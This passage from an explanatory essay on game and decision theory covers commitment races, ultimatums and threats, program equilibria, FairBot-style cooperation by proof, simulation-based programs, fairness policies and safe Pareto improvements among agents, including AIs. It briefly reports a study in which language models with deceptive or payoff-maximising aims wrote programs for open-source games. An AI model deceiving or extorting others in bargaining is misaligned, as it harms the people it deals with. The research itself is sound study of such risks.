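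Wei Dai gave another example in which extra computing power does harm. Two TDT-like agents, similar but not perfectly correlated, play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second can simulate the first completely. After the simulation, the second agent is certain of the first's move, so no correlation remains to give it a reason to cooperate, and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too, so each gets 1, when they might each have got 5 if the second had known less.

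A participant asked how the weaker agent could foresee any of this if it can't simulate the stronger one. According to another comment, it might still prove general facts about the stronger agent's program without running it. But then the weaker agent can predict the stronger one, so the ability to simulate doesn't give a clear order. Replying to a question in the same comment about why the stronger agent would bring about mutual defection, Wei Dai said that in his theory it had no choice. The part of the agent that reasons about mathematics was a black box, and the agent couldn't optimise how thoroughly it simulated an opponent. So the example may reveal a gap in that version of the theory rather than a general penalty for intelligence.

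#### When it is better to be second

Yudkowsky asked for cases in which moving second is not a disadvantage, and a commenter thought it only seemed to be a disadvantage because people kept choosing examples where it was. In war, it helps to know what the enemy will do without the enemy knowing what you will do. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a figure first. The advantage of moving second is even clearer in rock-paper-scissors.

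Yudkowsky replied that a player can also be logically first in rock-paper-scissors, by fixing the rule "rock if you play scissors" and so on, and then simulating the opponent. This only works if the simulation succeeds, and an opponent might choose its move from digits of π so far along that only it has the power to compute them. More computing power is therefore an advantage in this game.

These examples show that coming second isn't always worse, but they don't free Column from the ultimatum. The players in rock-paper-scissors, like those in Matching Pennies, have no joint gains to divide. The player who comes first is also at a disadvantage only if the opponent can predict the actual move. If that player uses a private die to choose each move with probability one third, the opponent gains nothing from knowing the strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row wants Column to know its strategy,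 because the ultimatum works only if Column takes that strategy into account.

### Threats and offers

Yudkowsky also replied that an agent doesn't have to adapt to everything it predicts. Giving in to threats gives others a reason to make them, so the agent should respond only to offers it wants to encourage. If an opponent has arranged to destroy the universe unless the agent pays a ransom, the agent should have decided in advance to refuse and die with the opponent, even if the opponent has decided to ignore its refusal. If the opponent offers to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits both, the agent should have decided in advance to accept.

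The philosopher Derek Parfit had considered similar dispositions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He defined a threat as saying you will do something that is worse for both people unless the other complies. If it would be worse only for the other person, it is a warning. He imagined people who can see each other's dispositions and never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. Among such people, someone who always carries out threats can demand and get the largest share of the benefits of cooperation. The defence is to become someone who always ignores threats, since nobody who knows this has a reason to threaten you.

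Parfit imagines that you have a bomb that could blow up the desert island you share with another person, and you use it to make them your slave. They free themselves by becoming a threat-ignorer. One day you forget this and threaten to set off the bomb unless they hand over a coconut. They refuse, and you both die. Parfit thought it was rational for them to become a threat-ignorer, but irrational to refuse. An updateless theory can count the refusal as rational too, because it judges the policy as a whole, not just the one occasion when it turns out badly.

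Even if Parfit is wrong about this, Column first has to decide whether Row's ultimatum is a threat. Row is offering Column a gain of 0.05 compared with mutual defection, but is threatening to withhold the 4 units Column would gain from mutual cooperation unless Column gives up 3.95 of them. Every point inside the bargaining range is an offer compared with mutual defection, so Column needs some other standard to choose among them using the advice to reward offers and ignore threats. Yudkowsky's later proposal to reject unfair demands with some probability also requires a prior view of what is fair. The advice to ignore threats is more useful when Row threatens something worse for Column than defection, such as sabotage in the asymmetric dilemma.

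### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the contest to be first a "commitment race" in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He claims that consequentialists, meaning agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that the results can be disastrous if they commit too soon. Such agents don't care, for instance, whether somebody's past malice created the options they now face. *The "Commitment Races" problem* opens with a note that describes its claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

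Kokotajlo later explained that an agent has a reason to commit before it considers what others will do. If Row works out that Column will issue an ultimatum, Row's best response is to give in. Row can avoid this by committing before it thinks about Column. But Column has the same reason to commit before it thinks about Row, and if both do so, neither has checked whether their commitments are compatible. This is the stupid-winner problem again, except that capable agents now have a reason to keep themselves ignorant of what others will do.

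Yudkowsky answered that races to move first occur only between agents who act like idiots when an opponent seems committed. He had developed TDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents could do no better than mutual defection. He recommended the same doubt about the claim that whoever is logically first gets $9 out of $10, and he was especially suspicious of reasoning in which the computationally weaker agent wins.

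Wei Dai was less confident that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to him to be stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory. He thought clever agents might simply do their best to win the races, or end up with a messy mixture of racing and cooperation. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't solve. He had been describing properties a solution should have, which rule out some proposals.

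A commitment can also protect an agent from ultimatums. As Kokotajlo pointed out, someone who never gives in can't be exploited, because the other player gains nothing by making demands. But that person can still suffer if they meet an opponent who has already committed to punishing refusal. Another participant objected to calling such opponents stupid, since they committed because they expected most people to give in, which may have been a good bet at the time.

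Kokotajlo and Wei Dai drew different lessons from human experience. Wei Dai thought people were bad at resisting threats, and cited governments that negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo answered that kidnapping is rare in most countries even though most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, but he credited governments with suppressing it. Two players who meet once with no government above them don't have that protection.

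An opponent can also defeat a commitment by not finding out about it. In Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing the steering wheel out of the window if the other driver is blindfolded. Kokotajlo thought this was less of an obstacle between agents who predict each other, but another commenter replied that an agent can refuse to simulate its opponent. If Column refuses to simulate Row, Row's ultimatum has no effect on Column's choice, but Column also can't make its own cooperation depend on what Row will do.

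### Updatelessness as a way of moving early

An updateless agent that missed the chance to commit can still act as though it had committed. Suppose an updateless Column predicts Row's ultimatum. Column asks which policy for responding to ultimatums would have been best from the start, rather than whether 1.05 is better than 1. If Row is likely to predict that policy and adapt to it, the best policy is to refuse. Column then effectively moves first without having made an explicit commitment.

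"Logical time" is the order in which facts become available through reasoning, with easily computed facts coming early. A comment under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* uses it to describe agents that are updateless about mathematical as well as empirical facts. When it benefits them, such agents commit to a policy early in logical time, so that even a predictor with little computing power will know what they will do. The capable agent can therefore answer the stupid winner by making its refusal to give in simple enough for the weaker agent to predict.

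But an agent that fixes its policy early has thought about it less. Kokotajlo described this trade-off for a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent reasons about mathematics for a while and then commits. It may commit to something foolish if it stops reasoning too soon, but if it continues too long, it may learn what other agents have committed to, and they may have counted on it learning this. He suggested that the agent could keep thinking about most subjects but put off thinking about what opponents might demand until it had a better theory of bargaining. This might prevent some foolish commitments, though nobody has shown that it leads different agents to compatible ones.

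*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that updatelessness solves only part of the problem. It can prevent commitments that an agent makes only because it failed to consider some impartial way of dividing the gains. But an agent still has a reason not to let its demands depend on the other's, because that dependence would weaken its bargaining position. If both agents are updateless and ignore each other's demands, they are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has a reason to be bold to the extent that it expected the other to give in, and their initial expectations may differ.

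The essay also questions the assumption that makes moving first attractive, which is that the other player will adapt. Row fixes its policy without adapting to Column's because it doesn't want Column to exploit it. Column may reason in the same way, so Row can't be confident that Column will adapt.

In the table of ultimatums, Row does better to issue the ultimatum if it treats Column's policy as independent of its own and thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that Column will cooperate with probability 1. If Row and Column each initially put this chance at 10%, both issue the ultimatum and both get 1, even though each chose correctly given its own beliefs. An updateless agent that later correctly predicts the other's ultimatum will still not withdraw its own, because it chose its policy using its initial probabilities.

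## The view that the game itself selects nothing

Two updateless agents can both issue ultimatums because each expected the other to give in, and the payoff table doesn't determine what they should expect. A branch of game theory leads to the more general result that if players can make their choices depend on each other's strategies, every outcome in the bargaining range is stable once both players expect it. Whatever selects one of these outcomes must then come from outside the game. The main evidence for this view comes from games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program.

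### Program equilibrium

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988 and is not the Nigel Howard who ranked strategies in levels. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned it into a formal theory. He starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a piece of text that other programs can read. Each player submits a program, which may compare the two texts before it returns a probability for each move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by submitting a different program.

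For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that works like the self-reproducing one from the 2009 LessWrong thread. It cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. In the running example, two copies get 5 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

The same method can support unequal terms. To reach (5.4, 3), both players submit a program with these instructions:

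- If the other program's text differs from this one, defect.
- If the texts match and this program is playing for Row, cooperate with probability 0.6.
- If the texts match and this program is playing for Column, cooperate for certain.

Column would prefer 5, but any other program would get Column at most 1. Row can't do better either, because changing 0.6 to 0.59 would change the text, and Column's program would then defect. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. With other numbers in place of 0.6, the program can give Row 5.79 and Column 1.05, as Row's ultimatum did, or favour Column instead. Both players submit the same text in each case, so identical programs don't guarantee equal terms if the program can act differently for each player.

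The programs must check the probability of cooperating, because a single move doesn't show whether Row is keeping to the terms. If Column's program could read only Row's move and always cooperated, Row could always defect and get 6, leaving Column with 0. If it instead defected whenever Row defected, both players would average 3.4, and Row would do better by always cooperating. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because the text they compare includes the probability.

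### The folk theorems

Tennenholtz proves that such programs exist for every game with finitely many players and moves. A program equilibrium can produce any probabilities with which the players might independently choose their moves, as long as each player's expected payoff is at least the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this minimum is the security level of 1. Every program must halt and return valid probabilities whatever the other programs are, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a language without loops. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that was well known among game theorists before anyone published it.

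In the running example, the theorem covers the entire bargaining range and many inefficient outcomes. The players could get 3 each by submitting programs that cooperate half the time with a copy of themselves. They could also submit programs that always defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the players choose programs. Reading each other's programs therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection.

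*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result for two-player games with finitely many moves. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer with fixed instructions. Each device responds to the other player's device, not to the move that device makes. This rules out contradictions such as two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50. Committing is also voluntary. A player can instead choose any move directly, and the other player's device can't respond to which move it is.

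The theorem covers every outcome that the players can reach by randomising jointly, as long as each gets at least the security level. One set of devices is enough for all of these outcomes. Each player names a lottery over the cells of the payoff table, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback move. If both name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw a cell. The draw is fair if either player picked their number at random, so neither can bias it alone. If the players name different lotteries, they play their fallback moves.

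Joint randomisation adds no efficient outcomes in a pure dilemma, so the two theorems give the same bargaining range in the running example. If the temptation payoff rises to 12, Tennenholtz's programs can give each player at most 5.17 on equal terms, while the commitment devices can give each player 6.

### Responding well and holding firm

The folk theorems confirm the 2009 commenter's worry about fair division. Programs that compare texts can enforce any division in the bargaining range, but the players need something else to choose one.

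A later forum discussion used a simpler bargaining game to test an algorithm that makes the best reply to any fixed opponent. Each player's program reads the other and returns a whole number of dollars. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount their program returned. Otherwise, both get nothing. The algorithm returns 5 against a copy of itself, but it returns 1 against the one-line program "return 9", because that is the best reply. A player who expects to face the algorithm can therefore get $9 instead of $5 by submitting "return 9", so two copies of the algorithm are not in equilibrium.

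A program that compares texts can prevent this by outputting a demand of 5 against a copy of itself and 10 against any other program. A player who submits "return 9" against it gets nothing. But a program that splits the money 7 to 3 between copies and outputs 10 against any other program is just as stable.

The algorithm's proposer wasn't sure that taking $1 was a mistake. As with the card marked "D", it matters whether the opponent submitted "return 9" because they predicted your answer. If they didn't, refusing only costs you a dollar. The proposer couldn't turn this reasoning into a formal rule, and you can't tell from the program's text why the opponent submitted it.

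Participants in another discussion ran into the same difficulty with mixed strategies. Suppose Row offers to cooperate with 99% probability if Column cooperates for certain, which would give Row 5.01 and Column 4.95. If Column is the kind of agent that accepts, it may regret that it can't make such offers to others of its kind. If it refuses and Row won't move, both get 1, and Column may wish it had cooperated. One participant described this as a balance between missing workable deals with stubborn opponents and getting worse terms than necessary from flexible ones. The right balance depends on how common each kind of opponent is, which the payoff table doesn't specify.

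### Cooperation by mutual proof

Programs that compare texts are fragile. If two programmers write the same program with different spacing, both programs defect. A more robust design might support fewer outcomes, because it couldn't enforce arbitrary terms just by rejecting every other text.

Barasz, Yudkowsky and others described one such design in 2014. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though this seems circular because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this result from Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement.

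Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the formal system can prove this from the programs' source code. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate, even if their source code differs.

Duclaux and colleagues analyse DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Because a real program can't search for proofs forever, DupocBot considers only proofs up to a fixed length. They use the proof assistant Lean to verify an earlier result by Critch, Dennis and Russell that two DupocBots cooperate if this length is large enough. The formal system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing DupocBot therefore can't gain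 by switching to another program, and two DupocBots are in equilibrium.

FairBot and DupocBot reach (5, 5) because they can only cooperate or defect. If programs can randomise, proofs can support unequal terms just as well. Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability 0.6 if it can prove that Column's program cooperates for certain, and defects otherwise. Column's program cooperates for certain if it can prove that Row's cooperates with probability at least 0.6, and defects otherwise. A proof that both programs keep to these terms would lead both to keep to them, so Löb's theorem applies as before and the outcome is (5.4, 3). If Row lowers its probability to 0.59, Column's program can't prove that the probability is at least 0.6, so it defects.

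Mutual proof therefore makes the wording of the programs less important, but it doesn't reduce the number of terms they can enforce. The terms still have to be compatible. If Column submits a FairBot that requires cooperation with certainty, the FairBot can't prove that Row's program meets that requirement, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have only partial information about each other. They say a player has undetectable deviations if the player could always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Similarly, if Column can see that Row's program randomises but not with what probability,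 Row can defect more often without Column noticing. Limiting the players' information can therefore shrink the set of outcomes, but it removes the bargain instead of selecting fair terms.

### Cooperation by simulation

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network, but another program can still run it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without simulating anything. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but the chain has a 5% chance of ending at each level. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies that move. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and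 then copies the opponent's previous move.

In the running example, a player who defects one percentage point more often against this program gains 0.01. But the program then defects 0.95 percentage points more often, which lowers the player's payoff by 0.0475. The player therefore does best by always cooperating, and two copies of the program get 5 each. Oesterheld also generalises the method to other strategies, so a player could choose one that is more lenient towards defection.

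Even a more lenient version of the program can't sustain (5.4, 3), because it observes only one simulated move. Row's expected payoff therefore changes linearly with how often Row defects, so Row should mix only if always defecting and always cooperating give the same payoff. That payoff can't exceed 5, because always cooperating never gives Row more than 5. The same applies to Column. So among the efficient outcomes in the bargaining range, these programs can sustain only (5, 5).

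A more robust program design does not settle the bargaining problem, because a better version of the program brings the other outcomes back. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes programs that each draw a random number of earlier steps and simulate all the players at those steps, which gives them a history of moves instead of a single move. Row's program can replace a 40% chance of defecting with a fixed sequence that has two defections in every five steps. Column's program can check whether the simulated Row follows the sequence, but it can't determine which step Row's real move will come from, so to Column the real move is still a defection with a probability of about 40%.

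Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's move. The theorem covers any outcome the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. In the running example, Row's payoff, 1 + 5q − p, is such a sum, and so is Column's. The programs can therefore sustain every point in the bargaining range except its two ends.

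The asymmetric dilemma from the discussion of fairness rules has no such separation, and there the programs can't even sustain mutual cooperation at (4, 5). Row can defect 10% of the time in a way that Column's simulations detect at most 10% of the time. Column's retaliation is independent of Row's real defections, so the two rarely coincide. If both players end up defecting 10% of the time, Row expects 0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.15, which is more than the 4 it gets from mutual cooperation, so it gains by deviating.

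The conditions in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* imply that the programs can sustain an efficient outcome of this dilemma only if Row defects with probability between about 0.18 and 0.8. This range includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, at 0.25, but excludes Nash's, at 0.15. The programs can't stop Row from defecting unless they give Row enough to lose, so the limit reflects Row's large temptation and the weakness of the programs' checks. It therefore isn't an argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

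If the programs share a source of random numbers, this limit disappears. Cooper and colleagues show that a version with shared randomness can sustain any outcome that the players can reach by joint randomisation, as long as each player gets strictly more than the minimum. This holds for every finite game with any number of players.

Without shared randomness, and under a mild condition about halting, simulation-based programs, which run their opponents but don't inspect their text, can't sustain some outcomes. In one example, three pirates can divide 30 gold pieces equally, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14. Programs that compare texts can sustain the equal division, but simulation-based programs can't, because a pirate can plan to defect only when it has drawn a large number of steps, which the others' simulations often don't reach. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes simulation-based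 programs can sustain in general.

### Choosing which program to submit

Kalai and colleagues recognise that so many equilibria create a coordination problem. They imagine an estate agent's office with a large, perhaps infinite, stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. If the two can't communicate, it is hard to see how they would choose the same contract. If they can talk first, they will probably agree on one, even though nothing they say is binding. The agents in the 2009 discussion could not talk beforehand.

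Someone could also limit the contracts on offer. Kalai and colleagues suggest it may be desirable to design commitment devices that lead only to efficient outcomes, or only to fair ones. But then the designer, instead of the players, has to solve the bargaining problem by deciding which outcomes count as fair.

Another possibility is to see which programs survive when players keep revising them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models with cooperative, deceptive or payoff-maximising initial aims wrote programs for such games, and the population converged to approximate program equilibria. The folk theorems allow so many equilibria that convergence alone is little evidence of which terms the population favours. Finding out would require examining the programs and how the result depends on the starting mix of aims.

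The strongest reason to doubt that the game selects nothing is that the equilibrium test is weak. A pair of programs passes if neither player would replace their own given the other's, which doesn't determine which program a rational player would write in the first place. In the running example, the symmetry argument also applies to writing programs, so two superrational players would each write one that gives both players 5.

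This argument relies on the players knowing that they reason alike, which, as a defender of the view can point out, is a fact about the players and not about the payoffs. But TDT agents are supposed to know such facts about each other. The argument also fails in the asymmetric dilemma. Row might write a program in which Row defects with probability 0.25, while Column writes one in which Row defects with probability 0.15, each believing that its own terms are fair. If the programs compare texts, both players get 1, although each would have done much better under either set of terms.

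## What happens when the agents disagree about fairness

Suppose Row demands (5.4, 3) in the running example, while Column considers (5, 5) fair. Row may simply want more, or it may sincerely consider its demand fair, since the equal-gains rule selects (5.4, 3) if each unit of Column's payoff counts as 2.2 units of Row's. If Column refuses every demand it considers unfair, both defect and get 1. The same would happen to two players whose sincere views of fairness differ only slightly. If Column accepts, it gets 3, but a Row that can predict this has a reason to demand (5.79, 1.05) instead. So Column needs both a fairness rule and a policy for dealing with players who don't follow it.

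### Accepting an unfair bargain without rewarding it

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that a player may accept an unfair bargain, but only if the other side ends up with less than it would get from the outcome the player considers fair. The example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that know each other's source code. They get (12, 12) if they always cooperate and (8, 8) if they always defect. An agent that considers (12, 12) fair should refuse (9, 14), because accepting would reward the other agent for demanding it. But it can accept (10, 11), because the other agent then gets less than 12 and so gains nothing by holding out, while both agents still do better than 8.

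To find such a compromise, each player prepares a list of outcomes, starting with the one the player considers fair, in which each later entry is worse for both players. The players settle where their lists meet. In the running example, suppose Column's list lowers Row's payoff by 0.02 for each unit Column gives up, and Row's list lowers Column's payoff by 0.05 for each unit Row gives up. The lists meet at about (4.96, 2.98).

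*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a probabilistic version for a player who can only accept or refuse an offer. A responder who considers $5 out of $10 fair always accepts $5 or more. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. The responder expects about $3.33, compared with nothing if it refused every unfair offer.

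In the running example, suppose refusal means mutual defection. If Column accepts (5.4, 3) with probability a, Row expects 5.4a + (1 − a), or 1 + 4.4a. This is less than 5 if a is below 4/4.4, or about 0.909. Column expects 1 + 2a, which is about 2.82 at that limit. The same calculation gives Column's response to other demands:

| Row's demand | Column accepts with probability just under | Row expects just under | Column expects about |
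|---|---|---|---|
| (5.1, 4.5) | 0.976 | 5 | 4.41 |
| (5.4, 3) | 0.909 | 5 | 2.82 |
| (5.7, 1.5) | 0.851 | 5 | 1.43 |

Row does best against this policy by offering (5, 5), which Column always accepts. Column can also lower its acceptance probabilities slightly further for larger demands, so that Row's expected payoff falls as its demand grows. Row gains nothing by convincing itself that (5.4, 3) is fair, because Column's response depends only on the demand.

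Column needs to know Row's payoffs to calculate these probabilities, but it doesn't have to compare those payoffs with its own. In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin (2024) advises a player who knows nothing about the other's payoffs to refuse all threats.

If Row makes the demand anyway, Column loses about 2.18 compared with (5, 5), and Row loses almost nothing. Most of Column's loss comes from the terms Row demands, since refusing about one time in eleven lowers Column's payoff only from 3 to 2.82. The policy therefore removes Row's motive for an unfair demand, but it doesn't compensate Column if Row sincerely considers the demand fair. Some inefficiency may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky proposed the policy in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can be efficient and also give players no incentive to lie about their preferences.

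#### Whose terms are on the table

Unlike the ultimatum game, the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't specify who makes the offer. Suppose the players consider Column's terms, (5, 5), and Row uses the same policy with its own view of fairness. Row thinks Column should get 3, so it accepts with a probability just under one half, and each player expects about 3. Row expects 2 less than when the players consider Row's terms, and Column expects slightly more. Two players who both follow the policy may therefore still compete over whose terms they consider, which brings back the first-mover problem.

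In the comments on the 2013 proposal, Armstrong suggested giving each player what the other considers fair for them. Row would get 5 and Column 3, which they can achieve if Row cooperates with probability 7/12 and Column with probability 11/12. Neither player would do better under the other two results, (5, 2.82) and (3, 3).

Under Armstrong's rule, a player's own claims don't affect that player's payoff, so Row neither gains nor loses by understating what Column deserves. One commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is unaffected. A pirate in Row's position would say Column deserves only 1. Even a tiny penalty for unfair claims would stop this, and Yudkowsky's version includes one.

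### When a small penalty isn't enough

A tiny penalty deters Row only if Row expects nearly every Column to impose it. Suppose most Columns accept (5.4, 3) with probability 0.9, which gives Row 4.96, but some always accept. If Row can't tell them apart and more than one in eleven always accepts, Row does better on average by demanding 5.4 from everybody. If half of all Columns always accept, the rest have to accept with probability below 0.82 to deter Row, so they lose more whenever they meet a Row that isn't deterred.

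People seem to punish unfair offers more harshly than Yudkowsky's policy would. In experiments he cites where two people split $10, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and only 45% of $3 offers. A proposer could therefore expect $4.80 from offering $5, but only $3.15 from offering $3. Yudkowsky suggests that harsh responses may make sense when some people accept low offers. A dislike of unequal splits could also explain the results, but responders seem to care about the proposer's options too, because they accept $2 much more often when they know the experimenter doesn't let the proposer offer more.

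Column's refusal also has to be final. If Row can still offer (5, 5) after Column refuses, Row expects about 5.36 by demanding 5.4 first. Commenters on Samin's essay raised this problem for ordinary negotiations. Samin proposed rejecting every early offer and using the probabilities only for the other side's last one. But an offer can also improve for a good reason, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and a player can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic.

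Players who choose only once can run into the same problem if Row can predict Column's die roll. Row could then demand 5.4 when Column is about to accept and offer (5, 5) otherwise, and would again get about 5.36. The policy therefore works only if Row can predict Column's probabilities but not the roll.

### Bargaining over the bargaining rule

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk challenges the proposal's assumption that Row will adapt its demand to Column's policy. The policy deters Row only if Row adapts. But, as with ultimatums, Row may fix its demand at 5.4 whatever Column's policy is, because it expects most players to give in.

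The policy would also work if nearly every capable agent adopted it. DiGiovanni doubts that they would, even if they shared a decision theory, because they could model the situation differently or rely on different evidence about each other. The best way to bargain depends on which agents an agent expects to meet, so agents with different experience may learn different methods.

Yudkowsky's lists of compromises face a similar difficulty. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs, Friendly and Clippy, that could agree to use the lists. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use them. It expects Friendly to demand more if they do, because Friendly will know that the two of them can avoid the worst outcome. Clippy therefore refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy agrees, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise. The agents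 now have to bargain over whether to use the lists.

A player might instead promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other's. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers two AIs that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. If one AI is known to back down after a clash, the other has a reason to demand more. Each may therefore prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

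#### What defenders can answer

The policy limits the damage even when it fails to deter. If Row has irrevocably demanded 5.4, Column expects 2.82 under the policy, compared with 1 if it always refuses. Samin makes the same point with a game of Chicken in which the fair payoff is 2, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and each driver gets -100 in a crash. Against an opponent who has committed to going straight, Samin's driver swerves 97% of the time, so they crash only 3% of the time and the opponent expects 1.85, which is less than the fair payoff.

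Samin also argues that committing early gains nothing, because Column responds to a demand of 5.4 in the same way no matter when Row committed to it. In 2026, a commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* cited Samin's policy as a straightforward solution for smart agents that follow logical decision theories, a family that includes updateless and functional decision theory. DiGiovanni replied that the policy shows only that Row's demand is a mistake if Row knows Column's policy. Row may have had good reason to expect a different policy when it committed. If Row thought that half of all Columns would accept 5.4 outright and the rest would follow Samin's policy, its expected payoff was about 5.2, so the demand was reasonable given its beliefs.

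Another defence is that players don't need to reason alike to avoid excessive demands. Row might read Column's code and see that Column usually refuses them, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni answers that a player with a high demand can likewise expect others to see its commitment and adapt. But he thinks fair demands are less risky, because more kinds of agents will accept them, and he doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm.

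The dispute is therefore largely about what Row should expect of other players before it commits. Column's policy is clearly better than accepting everything or refusing everything, and it gives other players some reason to be fair, but it can't ensure that they expected the policy when they committed. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has formally derived a solution from a plausible decision theory.

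### Making failed bargains less costly

If players can't be sure of agreeing, they can try to make disagreement less harmful. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how they bargain that leaves every player at least as well off as before, and sometimes better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. It doesn't require them to agree on a fair split.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work on what Tobias Baumann later called surrogate goals. An agent might make its representative care slightly more about a worthless token than about the agent's property. Anyone who wanted to extort the representative would then threaten the token, and carrying out the threat would do no real harm. The representative must be as willing to give in as before, or the threatener would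 have no reason to target the token instead. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a general theory in which players agree to give their representatives different goals.

#### A scheduling example and the main theorem

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to programs that can read each other. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for the people they represent. The payoffs are (3, 1) in slot 1, (1, 3) in slot 2 and (1, 1) in slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. The assistants could each demand their own side's favourite slot but agree to meet in slot 3 if the demands clash, so that both people get 1 instead of 0.

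In the general version, each program has a set of fallback outcomes that it will accept if the original demands lead to an inefficient result. The set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the original result stands.

The main theorem is that players have no reason, given their own beliefs, to reject fallbacks that give each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this is 1 for each. Such a fallback doesn't reward stubbornness, because the other player could have got 1 by giving in completely. The theorem has several conditions:

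- The players choose their programs at the same time, and each program can determine how the other would have responded to different programs.
- They can reach a continuous range of outcomes, for example by randomising jointly.
- If fallbacks that both players like at least as much as the current selection become available, the selection rule doesn't leave either player worse off.
- Each player is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these fallbacks.

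To conclude that players will use such programs, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an otherwise indifferent player accepts more fallbacks. The condition about punishment is the most doubtful, since it rules out much of the strategic behaviour that made the original bargain difficult. In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni writes that the published algorithm needs revision because it offers the fallback to any program willing to renegotiate, so a player loses little by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni also leaves open whether the result holds when one player can commit first and influence the other.

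#### Safe improvements in the running example

The theorem doesn't help in the running example, because the lowest payoff either player gets in the bargaining range is 1, the same as from mutual defection. If the efficient outcomes outside the range count too, the guarantee falls to 0. A fallback is more useful when disagreement is worse than surrender, as in Chicken or when Row can threaten sabotage.

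The players could still choose a better fallback than the theorem guarantees. If their demands clash, each could cooperate with probability 1/4 instead of defecting for certain, which would give each an expected payoff of 2. Suppose Row still demands 5.4 and Column still accepts with probability 0.909. Row now expects 5.09 and Column expects 2.91, so both do better than before. But Row also expects more than the 5 it would get from fair terms, so it has a reason to make the unfair demand. Column can remove this incentive by lowering its acceptance probability to just under 0.882. It then expects about 2.88, which is still more than the 2.82 it expected with the original fallback.

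DiGiovanni's agenda treats this as a general risk of making disagreement less harmful. One remedy, which it calls participation independence, is for each player to make the same demand whether or not the other joins the arrangement. This may not be enough, because the prospect of a safe improvement can still raise a player's demand. For example, a player might demand 60% whether or not the other joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't.

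#### Token games

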